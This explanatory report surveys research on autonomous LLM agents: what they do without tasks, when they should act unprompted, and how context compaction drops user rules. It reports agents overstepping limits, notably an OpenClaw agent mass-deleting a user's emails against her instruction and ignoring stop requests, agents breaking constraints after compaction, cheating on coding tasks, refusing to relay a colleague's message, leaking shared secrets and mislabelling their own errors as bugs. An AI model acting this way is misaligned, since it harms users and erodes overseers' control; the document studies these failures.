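In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, ran agents without giving them a task. He told each agent in its prompt, "You have no external task and can do what you want", but also that "all activity must originate from you" and that it must choose what to explore. The prompt also explained that the agent ran in cycles, that its memories would persist, and that its closing message in each cycle was a private note to itself in the next. The agent could read, write and search its memories and message an operator, who replied but did not normally start conversations. It could not run code.

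Six models did three runs of ten cycles each. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: carrying out projects, running experiments on the agent's own thinking, and philosophising about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
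| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began by reading about ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired methods for finding short routes. It proposed a "negative" scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics on a toy example and wrote a program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the code step by step and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes first instead, so it planned a new experiment with a looser prediction.

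The choice of model clearly mattered, but GPT-5, o3 and Opus may have behaved consistently across runs partly because of the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Szeider set it between 0 and 0.2, and such low settings make repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok ran at zero and still produced all three patterns.

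The set-up also favoured introspection, because an agent that can only write notes and talk to its operator has little to investigate apart from ideas and itself. The operator's answers contributed too. One Opus agent had modelled their exchange as a game and asked about its "win condition". The operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent built its closing reflections on finitude around that remark.

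### The same freedom, mostly unused

A much larger experiment from November 2026 found far less initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of public-service records on a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each folder contained problems an agent could find and fix, such as gaps in the data or reviews awaiting a decision. The 1,800 runs lasted up to 50 turns each and used one of three prompts: "Do what you want", an invitation to explore and decide, or a statement that there was no task.

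The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but they produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote nothing and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for a short summary instead, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

The models often noticed problems they could work on but rarely acted on them. Among nine of the models, 72% of the open-ended runs mentioned at least one of the problems in the records, but only 4.3% did any work on one. With a more helpful prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", the share that did any work was still only 3.1%.

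This seems to contradict Szeider's results, and one model allows a rough comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed active in all three of Szeider's runs, but in Kozachek and Srivastava's study it produced a file or a task in only 32.2% of its runs among the records and 10.7% in an almost empty folder. Part of the gap comes from how the studies count activity. Szeider would have counted pages of philosophy as a full run, but Kozachek and Srivastava count reflection separately from production. The prompts also differ, because Szeider's required activity and theirs only allowed it. Their agents also had no way to ask anyone a question. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, which is a sensible response when the records belong to a hospital.

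Most of the ten models were small or old by the end of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the experimenters used only with the more helpful prompt, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of them. Greater initiative therefore led to more false statements in the files.

Newer models can keep themselves occupied for much longer. Cloos and colleagues put 13 copies of an agent, each running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. A starting file described the agent as curious and easily bored, but nobody gave it an activity or a score. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. Over 30 hours, the agents climbed, built towers, bowled with the rock and tested the physics of thrown blocks.

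One of them laid out a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. Each time, it checked its list of earlier figures and chose a shape that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. This is a simple case of the goal-choice procedure, with novelty as the only measure of value. The same agent never set foot on a raised platform, possibly because its notes lacked the jumping technique that the other twelve had recorded.

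The play had some use when the experimenters later set measurable tasks. In an hour, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with 2 of 13 newcomers. The twelve cubes were enough for only two towers, so these agents had to know how to make more cubes by throwing the rock.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The longest public record of agents choosing their own goals comes from the AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest. Since April 2025 it has run a group of agents on weekdays, each with its own computer, internet access and memory, and a shared group chat. It started with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The organisers usually set a goal each week, but according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village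 works*, they also regularly let the agents pick their own for a week. Much of what follows comes from summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the project's website, which warns that they may contain errors.

The free periods began as short holidays between assigned goals. AI Digest records that during the first, in May 2025, the agents wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction epic. By August the agents had a full week free, and they spent most of it documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes.

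The organisers therefore told the agents to avoid documents and spreadsheets and to stop tracking supposed bugs during the next free week (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, o3 worked on a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers. Claude Opus 4.1 surveyed online courses and then wrote an AI governance framework, despite the instruction to avoid documents.

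AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) recounts how, when the bugs came back in December, two Gemini agents compiled an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". An organiser explained that most of the trouble came from the agents' own wrong inputs. One agent wrote a guide whose laws included "The environment is stable. We are clumsy", and the other immediately called further work on the atlas a waste of time.

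The free week of February 2026 was far more productive. The organisers urged the agents to choose something new and "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), the agents built a time capsule of the Village, a Village handbook, a directory of its websites and an interactive timeline of 487 events from its history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in a day, mostly on how groups of agents coordinate. Two other agents made guides to organising community events, a week after the agents had been assigned a park clean-up.

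Better models had made the agents more capable but had not much widened their choice of subjects. Although the agents had access to the whole internet, most of their larger projects were about the Village itself, the subject most readily available in their memories, chat and shared code. Headlong's agent Audel also based its first big project on its own harness, experimenting with copies of itself.

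The agents also took goals from each other. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes a week in which they competed to complete as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others improved their scores by switching to those games. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on. Apparently, these agents considered alternatives only when someone else suggested them.

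### Whose goals are they?

People who run such agents often describe the resulting goals as the agents' own. Binksmith says the agents invented their strategies themselves, then qualifies this with "probably" because the agents read the internet and receive email. Several experiments can show in more detail where goals come from, because they changed one source while the others stayed roughly the same.

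The prompt is the easiest source of goals to overlook. OpenLife ran six agents for about twelve weeks on a limited budget, and their only assigned task was to keep themselves going. At first they mostly reacted to messages. The standard OpenClaw prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the sentence "You have no independent goals". In late April the researchers removed this wording, called the agent "artificial life" and relabelled the two sides of its conversations as "Self" and "Other". Self-started activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of the new description, particularly because they made other changes during the run. Their measure is also loose, because it counts any chat message as spontaneous if nobody else has written for 15 minutes.

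Habits learned in training are the most likely reason that GPT-5 started projects when given the same prompt that led Opus to philosophy, and Szeider also explains the patterns this way. The public-service experiment also suggests that models have such habits. The models that produced the most in an almost empty folder were largely the ones that produced the most among real-looking records, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order.

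An agent can pick up a goal from its situation even when its instructions contain none. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task with the meaningless string "xxxx" but left the agent's earlier steps and current view in place. GPT-5.6-Sol could have asked for clarification, but it still took an ordinary action in 94.6% of its responses in an online shop, 81.3% in a simulated household and 36.7% in a simulated science lab. Earlier steps can strongly suggest a goal, as when a half-finished purchase suggests completing it. An agent that acts on such a hint is pursuing a goal that nobody, including the agent, has decided is a good one.

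The agent still has some part in choosing its goals. Two of the OpenLife agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one wrote essays, collected them in a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5, while the other composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The 13 agents on the island had the same model, instructions and starting position, and they also developed different pursuits. These differences came from chance and from each agent's earlier choices, which it had recorded in its memory. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky similarly argues that the Village agents can develop a persona through their own decisions because they curate their own memories.

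Someone defending the word "own" could add that people don't invent their goals from nothing either. A violinist's ambition may come from a parent's record collection and still be the violinist's own. On this view, a goal is the agent's own if the agent organises its behaviour around the goal and holds itself to it. One island agent did something like this. After celebrating a record of 50 juggling catches, it checked the timings and found that the block had never really left its hands, so it cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules.

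The main difficulty for this view is that someone else can easily replace what makes one agent different from another. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a social world of 50 agents with no assigned goals, then swapped either the persona prompts or the accumulated memories between pairs of agents. Either swap moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Anyone who can edit an agent's text files can therefore give it much of another agent's character, which nobody can do to a person by handing them someone else's diary.

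Agents' statements about themselves won't settle whether they have inner experience. Szeider had all six models rate every run for signs of it on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, GPT-5 gave the Opus runs 1.3 and Gemini gave them 8.7.

A goal can fairly be called the agent's own if that means only that no person specified it and that the agent's records keep it going. The evidence for any deeper ownership is weak, and the Village suggests that declared goals are often shallow. The "Atlas of Friction" lasted until one person objected. Undeclared habits were much more persistent. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. An operator can read a goal record and veto the goals in it, but the record doesn't include such habits.

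## Deciding when to act without being asked

An agent with a goal still has to decide whether to act on it now, ask somebody first or leave it alone. Developers call an agent proactive when it acts or speaks without a request for that particular act, and reactive when it waits for one. Even an agent that never chooses its own goals faces this decision, because it can be proactive about its user's goals, for example by warning of a deadline in an unread email.

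### What a request used to filter

A request specifies a task and shows that someone thinks it is worth doing. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare internet providers has decided that the bill matters this week. A proactive agent may start the comparison long before its user would have thought of it, but nobody has yet decided that it is worth doing. The user decides afterwards by reading what the agent produced, and the attention this takes offsets some of the effort saved.

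This could still be worthwhile for many people. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor M.G. Siegler (2026) argues that most newcomers have no idea what to ask for, which Siegler calls the "blank page" problem. Siegler thinks unprompted suggestions are the best solution, provided there are not so many that people switch the service off.

OpenAI's first large attempt went wrong in roughly that way. ChatGPT Pulse, launched in September 2025, researched topics overnight and gave each user a personal briefing in the morning. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, presented it as help for people who don't know how to ask. The article also mentioned Clippy, the animated paper clip that used to interrupt people writing letters in Microsoft Office. VentureBeat reported a concern that Pulse would distract the people whose day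 it was meant to streamline.

OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026, after nine months. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a blog essay, attributes this to three faults. Pulse padded its briefings with matters that users had settled weeks before, it misjudged when to speak, and it gave people more to read without getting anything done for them. OpenAI's own reasons may differ. It kept the useful parts as scheduled tasks and web monitoring that users set up themselves, so users now do the filtering.

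### A threshold for acting

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked out the basic rule long before language models in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper about systems in which either the person or the program can initiate an action. His example, LookOut, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, it filled in an appointment, offered to do so or did nothing.

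Suppose that acting rightly gains the user B, acting wrongly costs C, and the agent has a probability p of being right. Doing nothing counts as zero. Then:

```
expected value of acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is above zero when p > C / (B + C)
```

If moving a meeting saves the user 10 minutes, but moving the wrong one takes 50 minutes of apologies and rescheduling to fix, the agent should act only when p, the probability that the move is right, exceeds 50/60, or about 0.83. At 90% it saves an average of 4 minutes per move, and at 80% it loses an average of 2.

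Horvitz's full version also counts what the user loses if the agent does nothing when help was needed. If that loss is a further 40 minutes, the threshold falls to 50/(10 + 40 + 50), or 0.5. An agent may therefore be right to act on fairly weak evidence when a deadline is close.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of p. LookOut calculated its probability with a classifier trained on examples of email. An agent such as OpenClaw prompts a language model to check whether anything needs attention, and may never produce a number. If the model acts as though it were 90% sure in cases where it is right 70% of the time, each action in the example loses the user an average of 8 minutes. The probability also has to cover whether the agent will do the task correctly, because it can guess correctly that someone wants a meeting moved and still pick the wrong day.

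### When a question is worth its cost

The agent's third option is to ask first. Suppose a question takes q minutes of the user's attention and the user always answers it correctly. The agent then gains B when the answer is yes and avoids C when it is no, so asking is worth p × B − q. Asking is better than staying silent when p is above q/B. Acting without asking is better than either when p is above both 1 − q/C and the original threshold.

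In the meeting example, if asking takes one minute, the agent should stay silent below 10%, ask between 10% and 98%, and act alone only above 98%. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting alone from 83% to 98%. If asking takes more than about 8.3 minutes, it is never the best choice, and the agent should choose between acting and staying silent.

The same calculation separates drafting from sending and deleting. The minutes in the table are illustrative, and each question again costs one minute.

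| Act | Gain if right | Cost if wrong | Bar if the agent can't ask | Best policy if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a thread and draft a reply | 5 | 0.5 | 9% | Act above 9%, never ask |
| Send the reply | 10 | 50 | 83% | Ask from 10% to 98% |
| Delete old files with no backup | 10 | 600 | 98.4% | Ask from 10% to 99.8% |

An agent should write a draft without asking, because throwing away an unwanted one takes half a minute, less than answering a question about it. An agent that wants to delete files should nearly always ask, because acting alone is better only if it is wrong less than once in 600 times. Most of this difference comes from how hard the mistake is to undo. The harness can make mistakes easier to undo by keeping deleted files for a month or delaying each outgoing email, so that the same model needs to ask less often.

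One minute is a low estimate for a question that interrupts someone. Shamsi Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people for a 2007 study of email and instant-message alerts. People who switched tasks because of an alert spent nearly ten minutes away on average, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task. With interruptions that long, asking about a task that would save someone 10 minutes loses time even if the answer is always yes. An agent can hold its questions until a natural break in the person's work, or put several in one message.

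LookOut had two other ways to limit the trouble it caused users. It learned how long a user normally spent reading a message and waited about that long before offering help. When it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it could show the relevant part of the calendar and leave the rest to the user. A background agent that prepares a draft and stops there does much the same.

### Reading in the background

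OpenAI's dots follow this division closely. OpenAI launched dots inside ChatGPT on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents that can work on their own. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) says that when a dot has no current work from its user, it looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help, using tools that can read but not change anything. OpenAI calls this proactive research.

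One early tester's dot found, without being asked, that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and asked for his approval only before sending it, because that step would reach someone else. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives a similar example, in which a dot sees that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. OpenAI's scheduled tasks work similarly, and its help page *Troubleshooting plugins and apps in ChatGPT* warns that a task may need approval before it sends a message or changes outside data.

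These are the seller's examples, and they leave out the suggestions that users ignored. Reports from people who tried dots are mixed. Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter company Every, was rescheduling a flight when the dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request in an unread Slack message. The warning was especially useful because no request would have prompted it. But in *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) also found the version he tested too buggy to recommend, with frequent permission problems and dropped messages. A missed warning does more harm once users have stopped checking for clashes themselves.

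Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, at first struggled to see what was new, having already used AI with access to documents, email and a calendar. After a few days, the difference seemed to be responsibility. A chatbot user starts each conversation and decides when to return to it, whereas a dot monitors the matter in between.

Read-only tools keep C low but not zero. Every suggestion takes time to read, and Siegler adds that people may find one creepy if it reveals how much the agent knows about them. Each agent also reads for only one person. Reynar imagines a supplier who emails an office manager to say that a software subscription will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December. The manager's dot may well flag the message, but a colleague who had planned to cancel some licences in November won't find out unless the manager passes it on, because the colleague's dot reads a different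 inbox. Reynar sells software meant to fill this gap, but the gap follows directly from giving each person a separate agent.

### Codex's persistent mode

Dots look for ways to help with a user's affairs. An unreleased mode of Codex goes further, with instructions for the agent to give itself more work. *WIRED* found the mode in Codex's public code and reported it on 27 August 2026. According to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent keeps working until someone explicitly puts it to sleep.

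The fullest retelling is *AI开始自己“找活干”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The mode appears in the menu where users choose how much computing effort Codex may use. A file headed "proactivity" instructs the model to keep working after it has answered the request. It should create follow-up tasks for itself, choose them using past conversations and information about the user, and carry them across sessions. It also gets a tool for messaging the user unprompted, with an instruction to use it sparingly. The mode doesn't widen the agent's permissions, and the agent still needs approval to change anything outside the user's own system.

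*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the instructions in more detail. Before each sleep, the agent must write down its goal, the current state of the work, what would count as finished and when it will next check. It checks every one to three minutes during periods of activity and less often when activity slows. It must not repeat itself or send a message just because a timer woke it.

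The essay illustrates its rules with a hypothetical case in which a user asks Codex to repair an unreliable test. Codex repairs it, then watches the project's automatic checks until they pass, although nobody asked it to. It also finds two similar faults in the same file. It reports those and asks whether to fix them, because the user authorised only one repair. A real agent could easily read "fix the unreliable test" as "make the tests reliable" and repair all three.

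The instructions forbid the agent from widening its authority, but the model still has to judge where that authority ends. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026) recommends that developers write down a project's goals and forbidden changes in the instruction file that Codex reads, since a self-assigned task can't be checked against limits that nobody has stated. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* points out that the mode will be only as useful as the agent's guesses about what to do next.

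No public trial shows how well Codex follows these rules. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it was testing the mode and had no immediate plans to launch it, and in early September its servers still had the mode switched off. Telling the agent to keep finding useful work could worsen endless persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, which OpenAI listed in an incident report as one of four kinds of misaligned behaviour. The rules also forbid the agent to end a monitoring task by itself, so a forgotten request to keep watching something can run up a bill with no upper limit.

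### One agent for a whole team

The Headlong agent Audel works with a team, and all its conversations share one stream of thoughts, so it can connect things that separate personal agents would miss. Laude reports that it once reviewed two teammates' unfinished code without being asked and found that one of them had written a model's name directly into the program, where it would be awkward to change. A shared agent would also be more likely to handle Reynar's renewal date well, since it could tell both the manager and the colleague.

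On its first day, Audel sent a team member an unrequested audit of eight stale branches, which are abandoned side versions of a program's code. Ten minutes later it wrote again to correct its count. The correction was honest and useful, but it interrupted the team member a second time. By the threshold rule, Audel should have checked the count before sending the audit, because the audit could have waited until the next morning.

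Audel is supposed to set its own priorities, so it was working as designed when it refused to pass on a colleague's message. But the colleague then has to find another messenger, and may not realise this in time if Audel doesn't reply.

A serious drawback of the shared stream is that Audel is bad at keeping secrets. If someone asks what it has been working on with another person, it often tells them, even though the team has asked it not to. Laude's staff now assume that anything they tell Audel reaches everyone. Reading looked low-risk in the table because it doesn't change the files. In a team, the harm from reading depends on what the agent later repeats, and nobody can undo a disclosure. A personal dot that fails to share the renewal date has the opposite fault. Fixing either fault requires the agent to judge who ought to know what. Laude has not studied what Audel does when two people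 give it conflicting instructions.

### How well models judge the moment

Laude has adjusted how much Audel prioritises answering people over pursuing its own projects, but judges the effects mostly by impression. Several research groups have tried to quantify the same choice.

*Proactive Agent*, a 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues, introduced an early benchmark called ProactiveBench. It presents a model with a sequence of events on a user's computer, and the model must either offer help or stay silent. A second model, trained on human judgements, predicts whether the user would have accepted. The best system, a small model trained for the task, offered help every time the user wanted it, but about half of its offers were unwanted. GPT-4o's results were almost the same. Models that offer help nearly all the time have not really learned when help is wanted. When p is one half, the rule allows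 an act only if a mistake would do less harm than a success would do good, which is true of drafts but seldom of sent messages.

ProAgentBench, a newer test, uses more than 28,000 events from real computer use. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* reports that the best model was right 64.4% of the time about whether to step in. This figure can't be used as p in the rule, because it counts both needless offers and missed chances as errors. The distinction matters most when people rarely want help. Suppose an agent considers 100 moments in a day, and its user would welcome help at 10 of them. If it catches 80% of those and also offers help at 20% of the rest, it makes 8 good offers and 18 bad ones. Only 31% of its offers are welcome, even though 80% of its decisions are correct.

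After spotting a need, an agent still has to act on it. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) tested whether agents could search a worker's documents for a problem nobody had mentioned, identify it and choose the right action to resolve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, each completing the whole sequence 40% of the time. The agents that Kozachek and Srivastava left with public-service records also noticed far more problems than they worked on. Those agents were too passive, while the ones in ProactiveBench were too eager, probably because in ProactiveBench the model has to decide at every step whether to help, and an open-ended prompt never raises the question. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date, though the effect of the prompt may last longer.

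User studies suggest that the timing of an agent's help matters as much as its content. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers work with an assistant that offered help based on what they were doing in the editor. The programmers worked more efficiently than with an assistant that waited for prompts, but the offers disrupted them. Showing where the assistant was and what it was doing reduced the disruption.

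*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo et al., 2026) reports how 15 professional developers responded to 229 unprompted suggestions about code quality over five days of ordinary work. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came right after a commit, when they had just saved a finished piece of work to the project, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as just after they had turned down an edit. They took 45 seconds on average to make sense of a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for one they had asked for. The study is small, and engaging with a suggestion doesn't prove that it was good. But a harness can detect a commit far more reliably than a model can guess whether someone is busy, so an agent's developer could hold non-urgent suggestions until the next commit with almost no downside.

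## What the agent remembers, and how its rules get lost

An agent that runs for weeks reads and writes far more text than its context window can hold, so its harness must choose what to include in each model call. That choice affects how the agent behaves as well as what it knows. A user may type "ask me before you delete anything" once, on the first day. The rule can guide the model only while it remains in the context. Researchers use the term "constraint" for an instruction like this, about what the agent must not do or must ask about first.

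### Fitting an endless record into a finite window

The simplest method is truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest messages and keeps the newest. It needs no extra model call, but people usually give an agent its rules at the start, so truncation drops them first. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a memory component from AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit for building agents. The rule fell out of the context every time, and the agent broke it in all 20 trials. Keeping the first messages as well as the latest ones, and cutting the middle, prevented this in Chen's tests, but it wouldn't protect a rule that the user added partway through the run.

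A harness can also clear old tool results and leave a short placeholder for each. The agent can still see that it read a certain file last Tuesday, and can read it again. Clearing results only delays the problem, because messages and tool requests still accumulate.

The most common method is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents usually do this when the context window is 90% to 95% full. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average reduction from 100,000 tokens to about 550, which is less than a page. The summaries were about the same length however long the original was.

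An agent can also store its history in files and search them when needed. Nothing disappears from the disk, but the agent has to search at the right times. Salle and colleagues had the harness save the full context to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. On a test of reproducing research papers, this didn't help Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

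Searching is also a poor way to find rules, because a search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question. A rule against giving out home addresses has little in common with a question about a late parcel, even if the answer might include an address. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) ran 50 customer-service questions against 1,033 passages in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. A search by similarity of meaning put 67% of the applicable rules in its first 20 results. When the harness listed the applicable rules before everything else, the figure rose to 96%.

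Headlong summarises entries more coarsely as they get older and keeps the originals in a searchable log. The agent uses the summaries as an index to find the original entries. Laude adopted the scheme after noticing that its agent had a bad short-term memory.

A made-up example shows why this scales. Suppose each thought takes 100 tokens. The newest 100 thoughts stay in full, the 1,000 before them shrink to 10 tokens each, and the 10,000 before those shrink to one token each. Each group then takes 10,000 tokens, so 30,000 tokens cover 11,100 thoughts that would otherwise need 1.11 million. One more group would reach about ten times further back for another 10,000 tokens. But one token is too little to state a rule, so if a user gave the agent a rule during the oldest thoughts, it remains only in the full log.

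Retrieval can also fail without any sign. On 5 August Audel, Laude's Headlong agent, built a background process to bring related memories into its thoughts. The process worked when Audel tested it directly, but because of a wiring mistake it never received Audel's actual thoughts, so it ran after every thought and found nothing. Audel discovered this later that night because it decided to check the wiring, and it had a working repair 48 minutes after it started looking. It could not have detected the fault from the missing memories, because an agent cannot notice that it has failed to remember something.

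### The deleted inbox

The best-known case of an agent losing a rule involved Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". In February 2026 Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done this well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. Yue wrote in posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

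Yue blamed compaction, writing that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it and that the agent lost her original instruction. She knows the field and was giving a first-hand account, but this is still a user's diagnosis, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as such. Yue also left another explanation open. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop, although those messages may not have reached the model in the middle of a run.

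When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This reply is very weak evidence against compaction, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. The agent could have given the same answer whether or not the rule had survived in its context.

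Wang and colleagues recreated the case in the laboratory. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b almost the same request. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on but never approved a deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30.

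The summary had kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing from the summary (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). The sample is effectively smaller than 100, because the sessions continue from only 20 different summaries, each with five versions of the message to carry on. Even so, the experiment shows that the cause Yue proposed can produce what she saw, with a similar request and the same summary prompt. Compaction is the most likely cause of her loss, but only the summary from her own session could confirm it.

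### What to build survives, what not to touch does not

A summary is meant to let the agent continue its task. Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's standard compaction prompt, which instructs the model to record the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned, but does not mention rules. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares to restore an earlier version of a failing service. The summary includes the goal and the version to restore, but omits the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The agent can still carry out the task from this summary, but it will restore the old version without asking.

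Salle and colleagues found the same tendency in real work. They took 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction, and had a model check whether each one survived in the summary. Overall, 81% did. The summaries omitted only 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent might touch.

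Developers can easily overlook this because, as the same study shows, an agent's task scores can hold steady through many compactions. The main experiment used one harness, OpenCode, and varied when and how it compacted the context. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch or trained small language models. The harness compacted at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and at the lowest threshold GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

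The program-building task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, even though OpenCode's prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

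Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's code and notes, which it can reread from disk after a compaction to work out what remains to be done. The rules, however, existed only in the conversation. A developer who tunes compaction by task scores alone will therefore see no harm from losing the rules. But the study did not find that losing them caused cheating. In its runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

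The rate of loss varies widely between studies. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations, and their main set of compactors kept 17% on average. Many of these constraints were unrelated to the surrounding task, such as an order to write every number as a word, and most of the models writing the summaries were small. Salle and colleagues counted specifications as well as prohibitions, which raises their average of 81%. Neither figure is a general measure of how much compaction keeps.

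An agent that works alone for a long time is particularly likely to lose its rules, because they tend to be old. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a compactor kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% of those from the middle of the conversation and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. Calling a constraint important or repeating it helped somewhat, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions. In practice, people seldom repeat a rule that the agent appears to be following.

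### From a lost rule to a forbidden act

Losing a rule does no harm if the agent never gets a chance to break it, or would have behaved well anyway. Chen therefore measured both whether the agent lost the rule and what it did afterwards. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent worked on harmless tasks until the harness compacted the context. Then the user asked for something the rule forbade. Chen ran seven models through nine scenarios, in a total of 1,323 episodes, some of which tested attacks and defences.

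No model broke the rule when it was in the full context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The 30% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because every session ended with a forbidden request and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Tightening the summary limit from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%.

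Compaction mainly increased violations of rules that a model could not have guessed. Violations of a company's own policies, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models often refuse harmful requests even without a rule. A safety test that uses only obviously harmful requests would miss most of the problem.

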